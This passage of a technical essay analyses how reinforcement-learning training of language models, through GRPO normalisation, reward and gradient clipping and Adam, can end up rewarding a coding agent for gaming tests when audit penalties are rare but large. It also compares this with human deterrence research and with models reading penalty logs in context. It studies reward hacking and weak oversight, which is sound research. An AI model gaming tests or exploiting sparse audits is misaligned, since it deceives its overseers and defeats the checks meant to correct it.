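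Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this. A fixed baseline c lowers the push from violations by p(1 − p)c and changes the push from honest repairs by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two changes cancel. Using the batch average as the baseline multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N for a batch of N rollouts, because the average includes each rollout's own reward, but this factor is the same for every penalty schedule.

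The main objection to treating a policy like a person is that they respond differently to the size of a penalty. Under the small-sample and recency rules, making a large penalty larger has little or no further effect, whereas a policy gradient update includes the penalty's full size. At a given p, one punished violation under schedule A moves θ down as far as 149 unpunished violations move it up. If the penalty were 300, it would take 299 unpunished violations to offset a punished one.

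With small steps, the average is also a good guide to what happens. If η = 0.001, the policy starts at p = 0.5 and θ follows its expected path, p reaches 1 percent after about 54,000 rollouts under all three schedules. By then the policy has committed about 2,800 violations, of which auditors have caught 56 under A, 280 under B and 1,400 under C. Fifty-six penalties of 150 lower p as much as 1,400 penalties of 6, so the policy does not underweight the rare penalties.

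Some training programs are an exception because they replace part of the reward with a learned estimate of what the policy will earn later. If that estimate leaves out a rare penalty, the expected update leaves it out too.

### The average batch and the typical batch

An unbiased update can point the wrong way in most batches. Suppose a batch of 64 rollouts under schedule A contains 32 violations. The chance that auditors catch none of them is 0.98^32, or 52 percent. In that case, the violations earn 32 in total and the update makes gaming more likely. In the other 48 percent of batches, the total averages about −170. The average across all batches is −64, the expected value, but a developer who looked at individual batches would see gaming rewarded in slightly more than half of them.

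| For 32 violations | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average total payoff | −64 | −64 | −64 |
| Chance that the batch reinforces violation | 52% | 16% | 0.006% |
| Variance of one violation's payoff, q(1 − q)P² | 441 | 81 | 9 |
| Violations needed for a 95% chance of at least one audit | 149 | 29 | 5 |

Under B, even a batch with one audit reinforces violation, because 31 unpunished gains of 1 and one net loss of 29 add up to 2.

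Language-model training often compares rollouts in much smaller groups, each working on the same task. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the chance that a group of N rollouts produces an update and yet misses a rare kind of correct answer. Their formula also fits audits. If a group needs both honest and violating rollouts to produce an update, the chance that it has both and no audited violation is

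(1 − pq)^N − (p(1 − q))^N − (1 − p)^N.

For a policy that violates half the time under schedule A, the share of groups that reward gaming is 49 percent for groups of two, 92 percent for groups of eight and 72 percent for groups of 32. Groups of two often contain only one kind of rollout, which leaves nothing to compare, while larger groups are more likely to include an audit. So with groups of eight, a common training set-up, more than nine groups in ten could reward gaming even though the expected update discourages it. Under schedule C, the figure for groups of eight is 10 percent. Many of these systems also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which can change the expected update itself.

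Plyusov and colleagues found that failing to sample rare correct answers does lasting harm. In their experiments, raising the group size from two to eight improved a model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. When the policy doesn't sample a correct approach, that approach loses probability to the ones the policy does sample and becomes harder to find.

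I would be wary of reading this as evidence about penalties, though.

An audit is a rare outcome of a common action, unlike a rare correct answer, which the policy seldom produces. A policy that games the tests half the time keeps gaming them until audits occur.

A person tends to violate again after a run of unpunished violations, as does a policy after a run of unaudited batches. But they respond differently to the next penalty. The students in Barron and Yechiam's study still took the risk more than half the time immediately after a loss, while the policy's next update includes the full penalty.

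### Training that ends too soon

Training approximates the average only if there are enough audits. If each violation is audited with probability q, a 95 percent chance of at least one audit requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) violations, or about 3/q when audits are rare. That is about 150 violations under schedule A. If a fraction p of rollouts contain a violation, the requirement is about 3/(pq) rollouts, so a policy that violates in 1 percent of its rollouts needs about 15,000 rollouts under A and a few hundred under C.

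It takes more than one audit to establish that violations have a negative average payoff. With the expected penalty fixed, the variance of a violation's payoff is (qP)²(1 − q)/q, which grows roughly in proportion to 1/q as q falls. The policy has to commit 441 violations under A, 81 under B and 9 under C for the average payoff to be two standard errors below zero.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) gave an early account of this problem. Its examples were failed links in a computer network and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Frank, Mannor and Precup argued that if a learner meets such events only at their natural frequency, it learns slowly and its estimates vary widely from one run to the next. They studied how a learner estimates the value of its situation, not how it changes its policy, and their rare events occurred regardless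 of what the learner did. An audit penalty is easier to learn from in one respect, because it follows only from violations, but the learner still gets too few samples of it.

This is also where policies and people are most alike. Many of the students who sampled a button seven times never saw its rare outcome, and a training run that stops after 100 violations under schedule A has a 13 percent chance of containing no penalty. In both cases missing data causes the underweighting, and no quirk of memory or attention is needed to explain it. The policy has one advantage, which is that it commits more violations as long as they go unpunished and so gathers the missing evidence faster, while a student who has stopped sampling gathers none.

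If there are many ways to game a test and a penalty for one has little effect on the others, each would need its own 150 violations. The total could matter even in a training run with so many rollouts that 150 violations alone would seem trivial.

The noise also limits how large the steps can be. A policy gradient loses some reward while it learns which action is best. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) proved that with two actions, the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the step size is small enough. In one version of their condition, the limit is roughly the gap between the two average payoffs divided by the mean squared payoff. The gap is 2 under all three schedules, but the mean squared payoff of a violation is 445 under A, 85 under B and 13 under C. The largest step with this guarantee is therefore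 about 34 times smaller under A than under C.

The smaller steps cancel the reduction in audits that makes rare auditing attractive. Schedule A audits violations at one twenty-fifth the rate of C, but with steps 34 times smaller, the policy commits about 34 times as many violations before θ has moved equally far. A therefore needs slightly more audits than C. The step-size condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger steps might work in practice. A developer may also already be using very small steps for other reasons, in which case A would still need fewer audits.

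### Early violations and large steps

The factor 1 − p in the update makes the timing of a penalty matter. A punished violation under schedule A lowers θ by 74.5η at p = 0.5 but by only 0.149η at p = 0.999. Updates from unpunished violations shrink by the same factor, so the direction of the expected update doesn't change. But outcomes that occur while p is still near one half change θ much more than later ones.

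An unrealistically large step of 40 shows the effect most clearly. If the first violation goes unpunished, θ jumps from 0 to 20, and the policy's chance of behaving honestly falls to about two in a billion. A penalty of 150 then lowers θ by only about 0.00001, and on its expected path the policy would need some six million rollouts to recover. If the first violation is punished, θ falls so far that the policy practically never violates again. The outcome therefore depends on whether the first violation is punished, and the share of runs that lock into gaming is 1 − q, which is 98 percent under A, 90 percent under B and 50 percent under C.

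This is the small-sample formula with a sample of one. A policy trained with huge steps would respond to the certainty of a penalty and hardly at all to its severity, much as the deterrence argument says people do. But the mechanism is nearly the reverse, because the policy gives almost all the weight to its earliest outcomes, while people give extra weight to their latest.

At more ordinary step sizes, the policy commits more slowly. If it violates n times without an audit, its probability of complying, 1 − p, shrinks roughly as 1/(ηn), where η is the step size. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) introduced the term "committal rate" for the speed at which an action's probability approaches 1 when the policy samples nothing else. Plain policy gradient commits slowly enough to keep sampling other actions. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales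 each update, can commit fast enough to settle permanently on a worse action.

*Small steps no more* proves that plain policy gradient eventually finds the best action with any constant step size, provided that rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. But this can take a long time. In the paper's simulations, a policy chose among four actions a million times in each of ten runs per step size. All ten runs succeeded with step sizes of 1 and 10. With a step size of 100, one run was still stuck near a worse action at the end, and with a step size of 1,000, three were.

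A policy can also start out saturated because an earlier round of training rewarded gaming without any audits. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) warns that a bad starting point can leave a policy on a long plateau. On the expected path, a policy that begins at p = 0.999 with a step of 0.001 needs about 500,000 rollouts to get back to one half. Under schedule A, it receives roughly 10,000 penalties on the way, but recovery is still slow because each penalty moves the policy very little.

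Comparing rollouts in groups doesn't help such a policy much. At p = 0.999, more than 99 percent of groups of eight contain only violations. If an auditor catches one of the eight, that rollout gets a negative advantage and the other seven get positive ones, which cancel out and leave θ unchanged. In a real language model, the update might discourage whatever distinguished the punished attempt from the other seven without discouraging gaming itself.

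The experienced offenders in Anwar and Loughran's study also reacted less to an arrest, which their long records could explain. The saturated policy changes less after a penalty because of the shape of the curve that links θ to p. It would do so even if a programmer had set θ to a high value without any training.

### One run instead of the average

A developer usually trains one model and releases it, so a good average over many hypothetical runs may not be reassuring. Baudry and colleagues measured how much runs differ. Their policy chose repeatedly between two actions that each gave a reward of 1 or −1, with an average reward of 0.1 for one action and 0 for the other. They made 10,000 runs at each step size and counted how many received less reward than a policy that picked at random.

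| Step size | Failed runs after 5,000 choices | Failed runs after 20,000 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the gap (0.05) | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Equal to the gap (0.1) | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Twice the gap (0.2) | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Five times the gap (0.5) | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Longer training nearly eliminates the failures when steps are small, but with the largest step, training four times as long prevents fewer than a quarter of them. In a second experiment with ten actions, most runs either succeeded or failed outright, so the average described hardly any of them. Neither experiment involved rare penalties, but a rare, large penalty makes payoffs noisier relative to the gap, which makes a given step size risky.

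The railway passengers' records were also right only on average, but a railway can offset the fares it loses from some riders with the fines it collects from others. A developer with only one model can't average across many models in the same way.

The problem is worse when there are more than two possible actions. With two, the expected update always favours the better one. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives an example with one best action, one that is slightly worse, and many that are much worse. As the bad actions become less likely, the two good ones both gain probability. Unless the step size is very small, on the order of the square of the gap in expected reward between those two, random noise determines which of them becomes more likely. The probability of the best action may then be close to zero before the updates start to reflect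 the difference between them.

A coding agent could be in a similar position early in training. Most of its attempts fail, but honest repair and gaming both pass the tests, so both become more likely. Only the audits distinguish them. The gap of 2 is about a tenth of a standard deviation under schedule A and two thirds of one under C, so it is much easier to miss under A.

Lattimore's proof uses a continuous-time approximation and requires the number of actions to grow with the length of training. He doubts that three actions would be enough. His companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves that a sufficiently small step size avoids the problem in ordinary, step-by-step training, though he calls the required size "disappointing".

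### When one penalty deters too much

A rare, large penalty can also make a policy avoid the penalized action too strongly. This does no harm if the action really is a violation, but it matters when auditors sometimes punish honest work by mistake.

Suppose the agent can rewrite a whole function instead of patching it. Rewriting earns 1 more than patching, but a reviewer mistakes it for gaming once in 200 rewrites and deducts 150. These mistakes deduct an average of 0.75 per rewrite, so rewriting still earns 0.25 more than patching on average. With a step size of 0.1 and an even chance of rewriting at the start, about 5 percent of runs get a mistaken penalty within the first ten rewrites. In those runs, the probability of rewriting drops to 0.4 percent or less. Even with no further mistakes, the policy needs between 2,700 and 17,000 rollouts to bring that probability back to one half.

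Penalizing one rewrite in eight by 6 would give the same expected penalty per rewrite. If the penalty fell on the first rewrite, the probability of rewriting would drop only to 44 percent, so the policy would soon rewrite again.

Baudry and colleagues used the same kind of bad luck to prove that overly large steps can hurt performance. In their example, the better action gives a reward of 1 or −1, and the alternative always gives 0. A run of early losses can make the better action so improbable that the policy is unlikely to choose it again before training ends.

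Here the policy resembles people in mechanism as well as result, since both show the hot stove effect. In some ways the policy is worse off. People can often see what the option they passed up would have brought, but a standard policy gradient gets no information about the action the policy didn't take. The effect of an old penalty also doesn't fade with time, because θ changes only when new rollouts update it. The policy's one advantage is that p never reaches zero, so with enough rollouts it will try the action again.

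*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty that drove a language model away from good work. The reward was −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the model's written reasoning and 1 otherwise, which was meant to stop the model from copying the answer. The model learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guess, with what the paper calls "predictably catastrophic results". The penalty was small and certain, so the case shows the harm of punishing the wrong thing but is not evidence about rare penalties.

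Successful deterrence slows learning for the same reason mistaken deterrence does. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so the model receives fewer direct corrections as it improves. In the example with a step of 0.001, the policy takes 54,000 rollouts to go from 50 percent violations to 1 percent. Reaching 0.1 percent takes another 450,000, and under schedule A only about 23 of those bring a penalty.

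People who comply also stop receiving penalties, but they tend to start violating again as time passes since the last one. In this model, the policy doesn't return to violating, but its improvement becomes too slow to be useful, and the remaining violations are hard to count. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that such rare failures can matter once a model is widely used, and that sampling outputs directly is a very inefficient way to estimate their frequency. At a violation rate of 0.1 percent, a developer needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, and about 150,000 for the same chance that a schedule A audit catches one.

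## Training steps that cancel the size of a penalty

The expected update of a plain policy gradient depends on the audit rate and the penalty only through their product. Programs that train language models usually rescale the rewards, advantages or gradients before applying this update, mostly to keep training stable, and several of these steps shrink a large penalty to about the size of an ordinary reward. The likelihood of a penalty then matters more than its size, as it does for people who rely on small samples, but here the cause is the rescaling.

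### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. DeepSeek later used it at a larger scale to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, often eight or sixteen, and each attempt gets the advantage

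(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The division is group normalisation. Suppose one of eight rollouts games the tests and the other seven repair the function honestly. If no reviewer catches the violation, the rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s. The mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, so the violating rollout's advantage is

(1 − 1/8) / (√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

If a reviewer catches the rollout, its reward is 1 − P, the group's mean reward is (1 − P)/8 and the standard deviation is (P − 1)√7/8, so its advantage is −√7 for every penalty above the gain. The caught rollout's reward is −149 under schedule A and −5 under schedule C, but the update is the same.

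The advantages in a group add to zero, so the change in θ, the number that sets the probability of violation, is proportional to the sum of the violators' advantages. With one violator, that sum averages √7(1 − q) − √7q = √7(1 − 2q), which is zero when the audit rate q is 1/2. Below that rate, training makes violation more likely, however large the penalty. A person who recalls only his last violation has the same break-even rate, because his choices, like the training updates, favour whichever option turns out better more than half the time.

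This break-even rate, like the others in this section, comes from the training formulas, not from an experiment with sparse audits. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) supports the first step. It proves that when rewards are either 0 or 1 and k of G attempts are correct, the length of GRPO's update depends on the rewards only through √(k(G − k))/G, which is set by how the group splits. Normalisation gives the same advantages for any other pair of reward values split the same way. Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which changes the lone violator's advantage to ±2.47 but leaves the break-even rate at 1/2.

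### When several rollouts violate

If four of the eight rollouts violate and nobody catches them, each violating rollout has an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. If a reviewer catches one and the penalty is very large, the other seven rewards are almost identical by comparison. The caught rollout then gets an advantage of −√7, and the other seven, including the three uncaught violators, get about 1/√7 each. The four violators' advantages sum to −√7 + 3/√7, or about −1.5. A group without an audit therefore pushes towards violation more than twice as hard as a group with one audit pushes against it.

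For m violators in a group of G, the sum is √(m(G − m)) if nobody is caught, and with a very large penalty it is

−(G − m) × √(j / (G − j))

if reviewers catch j of them. Averaging over the possible numbers of audits gives a break-even rate of 0.25 for four violators in eight. The rate is 0.35 for two violators and about 0.22 for six or seven.

The next table uses the three schedules' actual penalties with groups of eight. Each figure is the violators' average summed advantage, so a positive number means training makes violation more likely.

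| Group and method | Schedule A (q = 0.02, P = 150) | Schedule B (q = 0.1, P = 30) | Schedule C (q = 0.5, P = 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One violator, mean subtracted | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| One violator, also divided by the standard deviation | +2.54 | +2.12 | 0 |
| Four violators, mean subtracted | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Four violators, also divided by the standard deviation | +3.57 | +2.12 | −1.46 |

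If the program only subtracts the mean, the product rule still holds. The break-even rate is b/P, which is 0.7 percent under A, 3.3 percent under B and 17 percent under C, so each schedule audits at three times its break-even rate. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, A and B train the policy to violate, even though the expected penalty is still three times the gain.

The break-even audit rate is higher when a group has few violators, so a rate between about 0.22 and 0.5 can leave the policy still violating some of the time. At a rate of 0.3 and with a very large penalty, training on groups with one or two violators makes violation more likely, and training on groups with three or more makes it less likely. In the one-choice model, the policy settles at violating on about 36 percent of attempts, and increasing the penalty further does not change that share. To eliminate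 the violation, reviewers would have to catch at least half of the violations, and at exactly half, progress would keep slowing.

Larger groups weaken the effect because they nearly always include some audits, and their standard deviations vary less from group to group. When half of the rollouts violate, training starts to discourage violation at a group size of about 37 under schedule B and about 280 under schedule A, so groups of eight or sixteen are too small under either schedule.

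A huge penalty in a small group also makes the other rollouts less useful for training. Suppose four attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while four fail and earn 0. After normalization, the passes normally get +1 and the failures −1. If a reviewer deducts 150 from one of the passes for gaming the tests, the three honest passes get +0.39 and the failures get +0.37, so training encourages failing nearly as much as succeeding. With a penalty of 6, the honest passes get +0.67 and the failures +0.13, which preserves some of the difference between success and failure.

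### What the division is for, and what removing it costs

When the policy solves a task only once in eight attempts, subtracting the mean alone produces a weak training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens it. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, credits this division with keeping the signal reliable when rewards are sparse.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation is a mistake. It gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, because nearly all attempts at such a question get the same reward and the standard deviation is small. They called this a difficulty bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the mean but skips the division. This makes the policy gradient unbiased up to a constant factor. They were writing about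 mathematics questions, but the same change returns the break-even rate for penalties to b/P.

Dr. GRPO also removes a division by the length of the response. Under the original formula, each word of a long wrong answer is penalized less than each word of a short one. The same division would weaken the penalty on each word of a long rollout in which a violation was caught.

The difficulty bias is more serious when measured by single rollouts than by the update from a whole group. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the formula gives its strongest signal on questions where almost all the rollouts get the same result. That is true of single rollouts, since the odd one out in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a rollout in an evenly split group. But Bay and Yearick showed that the update from the whole group is still largest for an even split, at 0.5 compared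 with 0.33 for a split of seven to one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the figures are 0.25 and 0.11, so the division narrows the gap between the two kinds of question but doesn't reverse it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that removing the division by the standard deviation gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, although those answers may be worth learning from. In a simulated training run on 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. Results with language models conflict. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which trained models on an arithmetic puzzle, found that the division generally made final performance worse. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call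 tools. Without the division, it produced the required output format 0 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent under ordinary GRPO.

Developers also differ on whether to keep the division. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for large-scale training, keeps it, while Liu, Dong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped it. A developer who relies on rare, large penalties therefore has to check the training code, because the method's name may not indicate whether the division is used.

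A middle course is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch. Every group in the batch then shares one divisor, so a penalty keeps its size relative to the other rewards in that batch. For a batch treated as one large group, the earlier figures suggest that a few hundred rollouts would be enough for all three schedules while half of the rollouts violate, and that more would be needed once violations become rare. But a batch-wide divisor no longer boosts the hard questions, which was the reason for using each group's own standard deviation.

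### Normalising each reward term separately

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for proper format. The usual method adds them up and normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues objected that this loses information. If one of two rollouts earns 0, normalisation gives the same pair of advantages whether the other earns 1 or 2, so satisfying two goals counts no more than satisfying one. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sum across the batch.

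Over five runs of the tool-calling experiment, the small model averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 81 percent correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2 and 76 percent with GRPO. *LightningRL* (2026) normalised accuracy and speed separately, and removing this step made training noisier and slower and lowered its best performance. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent.

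A penalty could be one of these terms, and with equal weights separate normalisation would make the problem worse. In the earlier example of one violator in eight, the task reward gives the violator +√7 whether or not a reviewer catches it. The penalty term adds −√7 if it is caught and nothing if it isn't, because all eight penalties are then zero. A caught violation therefore nets zero and an uncaught one nets +√7, so training never discourages violation in such a group, even if reviewers catch every one.

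GDPO's weights can substitute for severity because they are applied after the group normalisation, which therefore can't cancel them. If the penalty term has weight w, the lone violator's average advantage is √7(1 − qw) and the break-even rate is 1/w. For that advantage to be negative, the weight has to exceed 50 under schedule A, 10 under B and 2 under C. The size of the penalty itself still makes no difference. The final normalisation across the batch also shrinks every advantage in a batch that contains a heavily weighted penalty, though a large batch with several audits should keep the proportions roughly intact.

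Normalising each reward separately does protect what the model learns from the other rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that when training normalises the sum of the rewards, those that vary most can dominate it. A penalty of 150 is an extreme case. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that normalising a sum discards the trade-offs within it. In the example with four passes and four failures, separate normalisation at equal weights gives the honest passes +1.38, the failures −0.62 and the caught violation −1.65, so training can again distinguish success from failure.

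Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried making an easy reward conditional on a harder one, so that a model earned credit for a short answer only if the answer was correct. A developer could likewise withhold the task reward from any rollout that fails an audit. With one violator, a caught violation would get −w√7 and an uncaught one +√7, so the break-even rate would be 1/(1 + w). At equal weights that rate is still 1/2, but this is better than a rule that never discourages the violation.

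### Clipping rewards and gradients

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, with the nearest end of the range. It allows tasks with very different reward scales to use the same step size, and it protects training from extreme scores produced by a faulty scorer. With this range, an uncaught violation still gets a reward of 1, but a caught one gets −1 whenever the penalty is 2 or more. The average reward per violation is then 1 − 2q, so the break-even rate is again 1/2. The average is now 0.96 under schedule A, 0.8 under B and 0 under C.

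After clipping, the break-even rate depends on the gain's share of the allowed range. If a violation gains only 0.1, the clipped payoffs are 0.1 and −1, and the break-even rate drops to 0.1/1.1, or 9 percent. Dividing all rewards by 150 before clipping would keep schedule A's penalty from being cut, but ordinary rewards would become so small that the policy would learn little from them without a larger step size. The developer could also clip the task reward first and then subtract the penalty. Right-or-wrong rewards don't need clipping, so clipping matters mainly when a developer adds penalties to a program written for other kinds of reward.

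GRPO uses a different kind of clipping, which works on probabilities. When a program makes several updates from the same batch, it compares each action's new probability with the old one. Once the probability of a punished action has fallen by a set fraction, often a fifth, that action stops contributing to the update. A larger penalty may push the probability to this limit sooner but then has no further effect. As Bay and Yearick note, this clipping does not affect the first update from a fresh batch, so it has no effect on a program that uses each batch only once.

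Gradient clipping comes later. The program computes the gradient for the whole batch and, if its length exceeds a cap, shortens it to the cap without changing its direction. This prevents one extreme batch from ruining the model. If the program has already divided by the group's standard deviation, no rollout in a group of eight can have an advantage larger than √7 in magnitude, so clipping does little more to reduce the effect of a penalty. If the developer has dropped that division, a penalty of 150 is still at full size when it reaches this step.

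In the earlier example with 32 violations per batch, 52 percent of batches under schedule A contain no audit. Suppose the cap equals the gradient's length in a batch without an audit. Batches with an audit would normally move the policy much further, but the cap makes every batch move it by the same amount, so the policy drifts slightly towards violation. A cap 10 percent higher would stop the drift. Under B and C, the policy learns to comply even at the lower cap, because most batches contain enough audits to outweigh the gains.

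With a cap that low, the break-even audit rate is the one at which half of the batches contain an audit, roughly 0.69/n for n violations per batch. That is 2.1 percent for 32 violations and 0.07 percent for 1,000. Batches are usually far larger than groups, so gradient clipping does much less harm than group normalisation as long as violations are common.

A large penalty can still reduce what the model learns from the rest of the batch. If the gradients of different rollouts point in unrelated directions, 512 ordinary gradients of length 1 add up to a length of about 23. One rollout with a penalty of 150 would dominate that sum. Capping the total length at 23 would then shrink the whole update, including the contribution of the other 511 rollouts, to about a seventh of its size.

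### Adam and the rare large gradient

The last step is the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Adam and its variants remain widely used for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by

step size × m / √v.

Some weights regularly get gradients thousands of times larger than others, and dividing by √v lets a single step size work for all of them. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how far back the averages reach. At the commonly recommended β₂ = 0.999, v covers roughly the last 1,000 updates.

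*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that this division can make Adam move the wrong way. In its example, a number x between −1 and 1 gets a downward push of size C on every third step and an upward push of size 1 on the other two. If C is more than 2, the average push is downward, and plain gradient descent takes x to −1. Adam with no momentum (β₁ = 0) and a very short memory takes x to +1, the worst point in the range.

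For C = 4, the paper's β₂ is 1/17, so v consists almost entirely of the latest squared gradient. When the large push arrives, v jumps to about 15 and x moves down by 4/√15, or 1.03 steps. By the next update v has dropped to 1.8, and x moves up by 0.74. At the third update v is close to 1, and x moves up by 0.98. Over the cycle x rises by 0.69 steps, where gradient descent would have lowered it by 2. The rise occurs because Adam divides the large push by roughly its own size but shrinks the small ones only slightly.

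They also ran a random version with more ordinary settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Each step had a downward push of 1,010 with probability 0.01 and an upward push of 10 otherwise. Adam again ended up at the wrong end. Divided by ten, these numbers describe a violation that gains 1 and carries a 1 percent chance of a penalty of 102. The example is much like schedule A, except that the expected penalty is only 1.02, barely more than the gain. According to a calculation for a single weight, an expected penalty a little under twice the gain would have been enough to make Adam move the right way. In schedules A to C, the expected penalty is three times the gain.

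Adam preserves the relative size of a gain and a penalty when v hardly changes between them, because it then divides both by the same number. This requires several penalties within the period v averages over. If the expected penalty is three times the gain, audits are randomly timed and no other gradients act on the weight, Adam reverses the direction of training only when penalties are more than about 1,400 updates apart at β₂ = 0.999, or about 150 at β₂ = 0.99. With a batch of 512 rollouts and a 1 percent violation rate, schedule A produces a penalty about every ten updates, well below both thresholds. The interval approaches 1,000 updates only when the violation rate falls to 0.01 percent.

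A penalty that arrives after a long quiet period can lose most of its size. At β₂ = 0.999, its total push can't exceed about 32 times that of an ordinary gradient. Penalties 6, 30, 150 and 1,500 times the size of an ordinary gain push as hard as about 5, 21, 31 and 32 ordinary gains. The larger penalties also inflate v, which shrinks later updates to the same weight and slows its training on everything else. At first, those updates shrink to about a fifth of their usual size after a penalty of 150 and to a forty-seventh after one of 1,500.

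Later work has extended and limited the counterexample. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) notes that neither a random order nor gradually shrinking steps prevents the failure. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) found that no batch size smaller than the full training set is guaranteed to prevent it. The original construction needed a push of roughly 1,000 to cause the failure at β₂ = 0.999, but *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) gives, for every setting, examples in which no push is more than three times as large as another. With a long memory, v barely changes over a three-step cycle, so the opposing pushes in such an example must nearly cancel.

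All these results take Adam's settings as fixed and then construct a problem on which those settings fail. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) stresses that each pair of settings needs its own counterexample, and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) continues the argument that ordinary Adam converges on a given problem when its settings are suitable. A developer also starts with a given problem, because the audit schedule is set first, and can then choose β₂ to suit it.

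Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so the divisor never falls. In their example, it took x to the correct end. For a policy under sparse audits, it would stop the steps from small gains from growing again between penalties. But the divisor would also stay large after an extreme penalty, so one audit with a penalty of 1,500 could leave the affected weights learning at a forty-seventh of their former speed for the rest of training.

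## Language models that read past outcomes in their context

A penalty can also influence a language model without changing its weights, if a record of the penalty appears in the model's context, the text it reads before responding. Suppose the coding agent has finished training and now keeps a log of its past jobs. One entry records that a reviewer caught it gaming the tests and deducted 150. On the next job, the agent reads the log before choosing whether to game the tests again. If somebody deletes the entry, it no longer affects the agent's later choices.

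When a model reads about a penalty of 150 in a log, no formula determines how much the penalty counts, as one does in training. The model might average it with the other entries, ignore it, or never game a test again, and we can only find out which by experiment. The model is therefore in much the same position as a person who has pressed a button many times and has to press again.

Learning from past penalties in context differs from learning from them through weight updates, though the two are easy to confuse. A training rollout usually starts from the task alone, so the policy doesn't read what happened in its earlier attempts. If models misread records of rare penalties, that is a reason to worry about agents that read logs of their past outcomes, but it isn't evidence that training underweights those penalties.

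### An early experiment with repeated choices

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested language models with the repeated-choice design. Each participant made 100 choices and saw the payoffs from both options after each one.

The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024. In the chat format, earlier rounds stayed in the conversation. In the list format, every prompt included a complete table of past choices and payoffs. Each model played each task 40 times in each format, and 110 people played one task each. The table in this section shows how often the models and the people chose the first option named.

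| Options | Gemini, chat | Gemini, list | GPT, chat | GPT, list | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 chance of 1, otherwise −10, against a sure 0 | 85% | 74% | 82% | 90% | 71% |
| 0.1 chance of 10, otherwise −1, against a sure 0 | 14% | 16% | 49% | 33% | 28% |
| 8 or 0 against 6 or 0, both paying in the same rounds | 67% | 96% | 59% | 77% | 91% |
| 9 or 0 against 6 or 0, paying in opposite rounds | 50% | 61% | 51% | 53% | 65% |

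The first row is an enforcement problem with a gain of 1, an audit rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 11. The expected penalty is 1.1, so a violation loses 0.1 on average. A player who always picked the option with the better average so far would commit the violation in a little under half of the rounds. The models did so in 74 to 90 percent of them. In the second row, the risky option is slightly better on average, but the models mostly refused it. By these totals, the models underweighted rare outcomes about as much as people did, and often more.

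The resemblance does not hold from one round to the next. After a loss of 10, nearly all the models avoided the risky option in the next round, but one round later they were choosing it as they had before the loss. People showed the familiar wavy pattern, with risk-taking highest three rounds after a loss. Unlike any of the models, people who had chosen the safe option were also more likely to switch to the risky one after seeing it lose 10 (58 percent) than after seeing it gain 1 (48 percent).

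Horowitz and Plonsky compared the models and people with a hypothetical player who picks the option that did better in the previous round. In the first task, this player matched 81 to 98 percent of the models' choices but only 67 percent of people's. It would take the risk 90 percent of the time because 90 percent of rounds bring no loss. They concluded that the models and people reached similar averages in different ways.

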